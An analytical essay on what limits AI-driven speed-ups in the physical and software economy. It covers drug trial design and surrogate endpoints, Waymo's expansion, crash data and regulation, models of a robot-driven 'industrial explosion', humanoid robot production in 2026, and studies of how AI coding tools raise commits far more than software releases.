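None of these changes does much to speed up enrolment or shorten the gaps between trials. A faster review also gives officials less time to find mistakes in the data.

### Whether better drugs and earlier signs can shorten trials

Optimists reply that trials are long because most drugs barely work. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a drug with a large effect is much easier to test and approve. The statistics support him. For a drug and a placebo group of equal size, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

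$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

where d is the difference the drug makes and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much results vary between patients. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of proof. In the rentosertib trial, s was about 180 ml. If the true difference is 119 ml, each group needs about 37 patients. If it is half that, each needs about 146. Doubling a drug's effect therefore cuts the number of patients by three quarters.

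At the phase IIa trial's enrolment rate per site, 47 sites would need about 19 months to enrol 320 patients, and 52 weeks of treatment would bring the total to about 31 months. If 80 patients and 12 weeks were enough, the trial would take about eight months. That would save 23 months of a planned three to four years, about as much as Insilico's fast discovery saved.

However, the smaller trial would reveal less about harm. If none of 40 patients on a drug suffers a particular side effect, doctors can only be confident that it affects fewer than about 7% of users. With 160 patients, the limit falls to about 2%. A 12-week trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts or what the drug does to the liver after a year. People with a fatal lung disease might accept those risks, but people with psoriasis probably should not.

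Companies can also shorten trials by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The rentosertib trial already uses lung capacity this way, since counting deaths would take longer. The FDA's accelerated approval lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on such measurements while they collect further evidence. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* finds that these drugs complete clinical development about three years faster, which saves as much time as eliminating discovery would. Some of the difference may be because the FDA reserves this route for serious diseases where existing treatments are poor.

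Surrogate measures can be misleading. In 2021, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, though the evidence that it slowed the disease was mixed. Its maker discontinued it in 2024. The AI company Recursion had early success with REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, with lesions shrinking in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm the trend.

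AI might find more reliable surrogates by combining scans, blood tests and genetic data. But to learn which early signs predict survival, a model needs data on patients for whom researchers recorded both, and a sign that worked for one drug may fail for a drug that acts differently. Insilico reports that rentosertib reduced patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which are models that estimate age from measurements such as proteins in the blood. Nobody has shown that lowering a clock's reading makes people live longer, and a trial that could show it would take years.

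## Driverless taxis, from working software to city-wide service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Software steers and brakes using data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Google started its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of its prototypes. The software could already complete an ordinary trip, but the public couldn't order a driverless ride until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. The table shows when Waymo began paid driverless service in each city, in some cases for a limited group of riders.

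| City | Paid driverless rides since |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | August 2023 |
| Los Angeles | 2024 |
| Austin | March 2025 |
| Atlanta | June 2025 |
| Miami | January 2026 |
| Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | February 2026 |
| Nashville | April 2026 |
| Denver, San Diego, Tampa | September 2026 |

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, gives earlier dates for some cities. It puts the service's arrival in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, before Waymo could charge for driverless rides there.

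The second city came almost three years after the first, and twelve more followed in the next three years. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which projected a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. Growth fell short of that rate, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports "more than 500,000" paid rides a week in December 2026, across 15 markets. The fleet had reached 4,488 vehicles in November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

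### What a new city needs

Waymo first sends cars with human drivers to map the streets, including lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The software then drives with a trained person ready to take over, and later without one. Public service starts in part of the city. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* puts the first service area at about 60 square miles in Nashville and 50 in San Diego.

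| Requirement | What better AI could save |
|---|---|
| Mapping and supervised testing | A lot, if the software copes with unfamiliar streets |
| Cars and sensors | Some sensors, but few cars |
| Depots, chargers and cleaning | Little |
| Remote staff | Most of the work |
| Roadside staff | Rescues of confused cars, but not flat tyres |
| Permits | Nothing directly |

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) addresses the problem in the first row, how to adapt driving software to a new city without recordings of people driving there. Waymo has already made progress on the second row, going from 29 cameras and five lidars in its fifth-generation system to 13 cameras and four lidars in its sixth.

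Remote staff help when a car's software is uncertain what to do. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for such help 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. If each stop took five minutes of staff time, that would be about 150 hours of work a day, or 18 full shifts, for 44,000 daily rides. The real number is higher because staff also have to be available at busy moments, but human taxi drivers would need thousands of shifts for the same rides. Most of the remaining savings from better AI would therefore have to come from faster entry into new cities.

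### What the crash data show

A single good trip, like Mahan's in 2015, is weak evidence of safety because human drivers rarely crash either. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates are involved in 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. Even with no such crashes, a company would need to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it does better. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles, based on the human rate in IIHS's data. Waymo passed that distance only in 2025. Better software can't produce these miles without cars on real roads, and regulators decide how many cars are allowed there.

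Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, and compares them with police records of human crashes on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It adjusts the human rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate.

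| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Rear-end collisions were only 48% below the expected number, at 88. A driverless car has less control over those, since the driver behind usually causes them.

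The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 preprint by three IIHS researchers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. They took 1,692 crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not road crashes, and judged from the descriptions of the remaining 736 whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

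How much safer Waymo's cars are than human drivers depends heavily on which drivers they are compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo's adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's estimate includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Those choices are reasonable, but they raise the human rate fivefold. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its adjusted human rate, but only 47% lower than the rate from Teoh and colleagues. The 47% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, since its own count includes minor injuries that police would never hear about.

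Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Its results vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

### Who decides where the cars may drive

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In mid-August 2026, the CPUC approved an expansion of Waymo's service to 18 counties. Waymo began service in San Diego on 1 September, so its cars and depots there were probably ready and the permit was the bottleneck.

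In November, the DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had already paused them in May because of the same kind of problem, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, and resumed them at the end of July.

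Waymo's good crash statistics could not settle the matter, because its comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the regulator was acting on a risk that had not yet appeared in crash counts. No American regulator promises a company access once its crash rate falls below a set level.

Federal rules matter most for new kinds of vehicle. Safety standards are written for cars with a driver, so a manufacturer that wants to sell cars without a steering wheel or pedals generally needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo avoids the limit by keeping the steering wheel. Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its taxi without one. In August 2025, NHTSA allowed Zoox to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads, and in September the agency announced plans to rewrite some of the standards.

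Some places still required a person in the car in early 2026. New York's governor proposed letting driverless taxis operate outside New York City that January, but withdrew the plan in February. Passengers in New York City take about 20 million ride-hailing trips a month, which may be 8% of the national total.

Texas and Arizona have been much more welcoming than California. Texas had no state permit for driverless cars until a 2025 law introduced one. Yet most of Waymo's fleet is in California. Bloomberg estimates that in September 2026 Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and about 500 across four Texan cities (reproduced in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). Strict rules delayed service in California, but a large market and an early start seem to have mattered more for its eventual size.

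### Cruise and Baidu

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, operated in San Francisco under the same rules as Waymo. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at all hours. That October, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits, partly on the grounds that the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

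Rules alone therefore don't explain why Waymo grew and Cruise disappeared. The crash data is too limited to show whether Cruise had worse software. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars were or may have been mainly to blame in 22% of their crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo's, but those percentages represent only nine and ten crashes. Nobody can compare the two companies' crash rates either, because Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out.

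The Chinese technology company Baidu uses driverless taxis that cost about $28,000 each, far less than most estimates for Waymo's, and several Chinese city governments have encouraged its service. Baidu reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo. Cheaper cars and city support were evidently not enough for Baidu to reach that scale first. They may matter more later, when an operator needs tens of thousands of cars and has to compete on price.

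### Years to a tenth of American rides

Lyft gave 828 million rides in 2024 and has perhaps a quarter to 30% of the American market, so the national total is roughly 3 billion rides a year, or 60 million a week. A tenth of that is 6 million, 12 times Waymo's 500,000. If rides grow by a factor g each year and the market stays the same size, the wait in years is

$$t=\frac{\ln 12}{\ln g}$$

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Years to 10% |
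|---|---|---|
| 38% | Waymo's fleet, May to November 2026 | 7.7 |
| 50% | Its California rides, September 2025 to September 2026 | 6.1 |
| 100% | Its national rides, roughly, from April 2025 to early 2026 | 3.6 |
| 280% | Its plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 | 1.9 |

The first row takes its growth rate from the number of vehicles in two recalls, 3,791 in May and 4,488 in November. At that rate, driverless taxis would supply 10% of rides in mid-2034. If the whole market also grew by 10% a year, reaching that share would take about 11 years instead of eight. But Waymo's figure of 500,000 is a minimum that the company has repeated for months. If the true figure is already 700,000, the time in the first row would be about a year shorter, and rivals' rides would shorten it further.

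*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) describes the plan for 20,000 cars and reports that Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in October. To carry out the plan, the company would have to add almost 1,200 cars a month, compared with about 110 a month between the two recalls. At today's 111 weekly rides per car, 20,000 cars would provide 2.2 million rides a week, less than 4% of the market. Reaching 10% would take about 54,000 cars. A manufacturer limited to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would need more than 20 years to build that many.

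Adding cars doesn't always increase rides either. Hubbard finds that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1%. The fleet may have outgrown demand over the summer, or Waymo may have been preparing new areas. The freeway pause probably also reduced rides, which recovered strongly in September after the pause ended. If demand is becoming the bottleneck, Waymo will need lower fares or a wider service area as well as more cars.

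### Caution that saved lives, or delay that cost them

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, and with 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles, a year of service at its present size prevents about 40 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo itself estimated that it prevents one every eight days. On these numbers, rules that kept a service of this size off the road led to about 40 more such crashes each year, and a service that provided a tenth of American rides would prevent nearly 500 a year. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety officials, supports this case against delay. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record.

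The safety benefit shrinks if driverless taxis add traffic. With 47.9% of miles empty, a driverless taxi drives 1.9 miles for each mile it carries a passenger. Per passenger mile, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes would be about 39% below the human rate instead of 68%. This correction is right when the taxi replaces a trip in someone's own car, but too large when it replaces an Uber ride, because Uber drivers also drive empty between customers.

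The calculation also assumes that the cars would have been equally safe earlier. Waymo's current safety record comes from software that improved over years of limited service. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, before Cruise's crash, and both companies' programmes later ended. A faster rollout might have caused more such crashes and led states to close their roads to every company, just as drug regulators sometimes halt a trial after a death.

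Another reason for caution is that every car runs much the same software, so a fault can affect the whole fleet at once, unlike one driver's misjudgment of a flooded road. In Waymo's flooding recall, regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars had the defect. Keeping the fleet small limits the harm from undiscovered faults. Shared software also lets the company repair every car quickly. Waymo finished updating its cars to respond better to police hand signals on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

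But a quick repair may not work. NHTSA is investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a late-2025 update that was supposed to prevent it. Faults like this one, which Waymo believed it had fixed, are the strongest reason to expand gradually. The case is weaker for ordinary city streets, where the company has evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving and where waiting for a permit, as in San Diego, probably prevented few crashes.

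## Robots, and whether industry can expand itself

Waymo's cars drive themselves, but people still build them, clean them and change their tyres. People also build power stations and prepare the reagents in automated laboratories. The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI could eventually do this work too by controlling robots. If robots could build power stations, chip factories and more robots, the limits on building would ease as the number of robots grew.

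Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, call this an "industrial explosion". In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps by telling a novice through an earpiece which cable to connect next. Robots then replace the workers, and automated factories make the parts for more automated factories. Eventually, machines build products atom by atom. Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated in 2025 that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with today's manufacturing methods. Davidson and MacAskill consider doubling times of about a week with more advanced technology.

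They also think the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger in industry than in software. A second identical factory doubles output without any new ideas, whereas each improvement to an algorithm makes the next one harder to find.

### Growth when machines do all the work

Capital means the buildings, machines and other equipment used in production. If output rises in step with capital, both grow each year by

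$$g=\frac{i}{v}-\delta$$

where i is the share of output that goes into new capital, v is the value of capital divided by yearly output, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Suppose capital is worth 2.5 times yearly output and 5% of it wears out. An economy that invests 20% of its output then adds 8% to its capital and loses 5%, so capital grows 3% a year. An economy run entirely by machines has no workers to feed and house, so its owners might invest 80%. Capital would then grow 27% a year and double in about 2.9 years.

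An ordinary country couldn't reach 27% growth just by saving more, because it would soon have more machines than people to run them. If labour earns two thirds of income, 27% more capital with the same workforce raises output by only about 8%, and each further increase adds less. In the machine economy, new capital includes machines that do the work of people, so output rises by the full 27%.

| Machine economy | Growth a year | Doubling time |
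|---|---|---|
| 80% invested | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 80% invested, new capital takes three years to start working | 16% | 4.8 years |
| 50% invested | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 80% invested, capital worth 5 times output | 11% | 6.6 years |

Growth stays far above today's rate in every row. Only an essential input that machines can't multiply would bring it down to ordinary levels. If permitted building sites increase by 3% a year and nothing can replace them, growth in the whole economy eventually slows to 3%, however much its owners invest. Fast growth therefore depends on labour, land, minerals and permits not being scarce.

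### An estimate from industrial data

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on 398 American industries instead of a single ratio of capital to output. Government tables list what each industry buys from the others, such as the steel that carmakers buy and the electricity that steelmakers buy. Binder adds data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculates which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest if robots and computers did all the work.

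In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in today's economy, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. This difference is the main reason Binder's economy grows faster than the one in the table above, whose capital includes houses, shops and offices. The table below shows his doubling times when factories run around the clock. Each row adds a cost to those in the rows above it.

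| Included in the calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and the computers to run them | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

The doubling time depends only weakly on the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

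The United States couldn't start at this pace because it produces too little metal and machinery. Binder models the transition in a later part of the series, using energy production to measure the economy's size. If owners in the model invest half of output and new capital takes six months to start working, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. By comparison, American private investment is currently about 18% of GDP.

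A six-month delay is optimistic, since buyers now wait years for a large transformer. Much of that wait is for space at factories that are already full, and robots could build more factories. But people would have to build the first robot-run factories, at something like today's speed. Binder accepts that early delays could be longer than he models.

Energy is also the slowest industry to reproduce itself. In an all-electric economy powered by today's solar panels, Binder finds that the power industry takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, while machine-tool makers take about a month. Fossil fuels would be faster, but building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Binder also sketches a minimal solar power system with thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. It could double in ten days to a month, so very short doubling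 times have some physical basis. But the design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder leaves open whether robots or chips would take longer to reproduce than the power supply.

### What could stay scarce

Ordinary metals look like a minor obstacle. Binder estimates that as ores worsen over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, which barely changes the growth rate. His minimal solar design would not use up known copper reserves until it supplied about 60 times the world's present power. Caesium and iodine would run short much sooner, though other designs might avoid caesium, and seawater contains iodine.

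Advanced chips are a more serious worry. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the most advanced chip production might be too complex to double every year, however much money goes into it. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail. A small share doesn't rule out a bottleneck, since memory is also a small part of the economy and its makers expect to fall short of demand until 2030 despite record profits. The industries in Binder's data are also too broad to show dependence on a single supplier, such as ASML for the finest lithography.

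Permits depend on politics. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition would make it hard for countries to hold growth back. If two equal countries could each grow at his maximum rate, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. That gap might persuade a government that fears its rivals, but it would do less to persuade Texan voters, who objected to data centres while the United States was already competing with China over AI.

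Another reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubles so fast. People don't need a new car every few weeks. Competition is part of the answer here too, since governments might still want more weapons and owners might want more data centres. But an 80% investment rate would require somebody to keep choosing these over consumption.

Binder concludes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. That seems largely right, but full automation is a demanding condition. In Jones and Tonetti's model, leaving even 5% of tasks to people limits the gain to a factor of about 3.6. For growth to be fast, robots therefore have to do nearly everything, including repairs and installations that differ every time.

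### Robots in late 2026

Most current counts cover humanoid robots, which have arms, hands and usually legs, and so can in principle work in places built for people. Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year.

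IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that another research firm, Counterpoint, counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 since January. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. If 2026 shipments total about 54,000, they would have to grow three- to fourfold a year to reach that range. Counterpoint's figures for this year imply roughly 2.7-fold annual growth, slightly less than the low end requires, so reaching it isn't absurd.

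Few of these robots do the work that the industrial explosion needs. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve or guide visitors in parks, shops and public places. The largest maker, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 at Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. The second largest, Unitree, sells mainly to researchers, schools and entertainment customers. Robots in factories and warehouses are still mostly at the proof-of-concept stage, although Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. A project with the delivery company Meituan has taken one harder job beyond a trial and now uses robots in the daily operation of pharmacies. Using robots in shops that are always open and keep changing their stock reveals faults that laboratory tests miss.

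The prices of humanoid robots have fallen further than their usefulness has risen. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in almost $300 million in revenue, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, since the revenue may include other products and services. Binder puts the price of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which may fit more capable models. If AgiBot's average is typical, companies already sell robots for close to the $30,000 Binder assumes in his calculation, but those robots can't do the work he assumes.

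A robot's value depends on how much work it does. Binder assumes that a robot replaces labour worth $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. That labour is worth about $260,000, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year at half a person's speed replaces $30,000 of labour and takes a year to pay for itself. If someone has to watch it the whole time, it saves nothing. It also has to be very reliable. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time still fails nearly one in five 20-step jobs, and at 99.9% it fails about one in 50.

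Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is the most ambitious attempt to sell such machines for industrial work. In October 2026, the company said it had built the first production-quality units in Fremont, California. It wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). At that rate, Tesla would make more humanoids in two weeks than Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. But iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026) notes that Tesla hasn't disclosed its current output, and that the $20,000 price Elon Musk once suggested is unconfirmed.

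Musk also told investors that the hands, durability and AI still need work, and he now expects to deliver robots to customers in late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) finds that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same obstacles. Tesla's engineers still have to work through about 10,000 components and production parts, and China limits supplies of the rare-earth magnets the robots need, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Mineral supply can therefore slow production of the first robots even if the Earth holds plenty for later ones.

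### Too few robots to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable collection records how hard to grip a wet glass or how a cable bends as someone pushes it into a socket. Robots can practice easily in simulation, but the simulator has to get friction and soft materials right.

Musk contrasts Optimus with Tesla's cars, millions of which send the company driving data. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes Tesla's plan to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and feed the results into the next AI model. If 10,000 robots practised 16 hours a day, they would collect 58 million hours of experience a year. That could be plenty if the tasks are varied enough, since every robot can use what one has learned. But Tesla has to build and maintain thousands of robots before they bring in any revenue.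 Robots already at work could provide data more cheaply, though data from greeting theme park visitors would do little to help a robot wire a building.

### Moravec's paradox and the value of human work

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that machines often do badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, but do well at tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. This is called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution improved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort.

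Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses the paradox to ask whether human labour would keep its value. He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which sufficient computing power can do any job, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara divides work into mental tasks X_c and physical tasks X_p:

$$Y=X_c^{\,1-\beta}\,X_p^{\,\beta}$$

If no amount of computing can do the essential physical tasks, people keep doing them and earn a constant share β of all income. If β is one half, workers continue to earn half of all income as the economy grows. The share stays constant because the model assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. If σ were below 1, physical work would take a growing share of income and limit total output.

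Bara assumes without proof that machines can never do some physical tasks. If those tasks just need a great deal of computing, they delay full automation but don't prevent it. In his example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of mental work, and machines take over the physical tasks after 92 years. But the example assumes that computing capacity grows by 22% a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 92 years shrink to about 15, or 20 if the example's workforce is increased from 500,000 to the size of America's.

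Bara's figure for physical work is about 300 times the estimate of the human brain's computing power that Binder uses, though that estimate is uncertain by a factor of thousands. Brains control hands well, so computing power seems unlikely to limit robots permanently. For now, making durable hands and getting enough training data look like harder problems, and Bara's model includes neither.

### Distant limits and slow building

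Chip efficiency and production are still far below their ultimate physical limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient. It also estimates that chip production could grow about 300,000-fold using only energy captured on Earth, because solar power could increase energy capture 3,000-fold and AI chips could use 100 times their present share of electricity.

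How long that room lasts depends on the growth rate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) compares the world's energy use with the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 8,600 times as large. At 3% growth a year, energy use would equal that sunlight in about 300 years. The 27% economy would get there in 38 years, and an economy that doubles every 1.2 years would get there in 16. Both would take longer if they came to produce more with the same energy.

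Waste heat could become a problem sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when heat from fuels or fusion would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, but people would object to much less warming than that. By the same method, roughly 250 to 300 times today's energy use, reached after about eight doublings, would warm the surface by about 3°C. Solar power would add less heat, since the Earth already absorbs most of that sunlight.

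The world has enough copper and sunlight for many more power stations, so these ceilings don't explain why a data centre waits years for power in 2026. It waits because there are too few turbine factories and trained workers to build power stations quickly. Until robots can do that work, any speed-up has to come from the first of Forethought's stages, in which AI directs people. The trial with laboratory novices was a small test of that idea and found no large benefit from the models of mid-2025, though connecting cables may be easier to explain than growing cells.

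## Software, where code grows faster than finished products

Unlike work that depends on turbines, patients or robots, making software has few physical limits apart from the chips that run AI models. Copies cost almost nothing, the internet delivers them in minutes, and AI models have learned from vast amounts of existing code. If AI raises the output of finished software much less than the output of code, the reasons are probably people, organisations and demand.

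Writing code is only one step in producing software. Someone first decides what to build, then a developer writes the code and saves each finished piece as a "commit". One or more commits make up a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared program. Colleagues review the proposal, automatic tests check that nothing else has broken, and someone looks for security holes. Eventually the team publishes a numbered version, called a release, which users then have to find, install and learn to use.

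### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches the later steps. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, who were starting to use three kinds of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An autonomous agent takes on a whole task and returns a pull request.

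Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same weeks would be misleading, because many developers use AI without leaving any public trace. The table shows how much each tool raised weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the last column adds the three effects together.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All tools |
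|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Commits rise by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Since developers chose when to adopt, some of the increase could come from people trying a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages programs, was associated with a lasting 23% rise. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

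The average increase of 20% in releases is less certain because the estimates vary widely between tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, published 29% more releases, but the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were both close to zero. This doesn't show that Claude Code is better, because different people choose different tools.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, find a much smaller effect even on coding. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

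### How much of a release is coding

Suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and releases rise 1.3 times. Amdahl's law, which gave the result for the 100-day project, then shows what fraction p of the work behind a release was coding:

$$1.3=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/2.8}$$

The answer is about 36%. Infinitely fast coding would therefore give at most 1/(1−0.36), or 1.56 times as many releases.

This calculation sets a maximum against an average. The 2.8 is the effect of all three tools on commits. The 1.3 leaves out autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rise 2.45 times. The result also depends on which row of the table stands for coding:

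| Measure of coding, without autonomous agents | Rise | Coding's share of a release | Most that infinitely fast coding could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10.7 times | 25% | 1.34 times |
| Commits | 2.45 times | 39% | 1.64 times |
| Pull requests | 1.77 times | 53% | 2.14 times |

Weak demand could make all of these ceilings too low. A developer who could publish twice as often may not do so if users are happy with one update a month. The number of releases then understates how much AI speeds up the work. It also understates the speedup if releases become bigger but not more frequent.

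Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model, in which each step combines what arrives from the previous step with people's own work. If the amount that arrives rises by a factor A, the step's output rises by a factor

$$G=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where θ measures how strongly the step's output responds to what arrives, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between that input and human work. The G of one step becomes the A of the next. Autocomplete speeds up only the writing of code, so they fitted the model to its effects and found θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With these values, 228% more code becomes 55% more files, 30% more commits and finally 9% more releases, close to the measured 51%, 36% and 10%.

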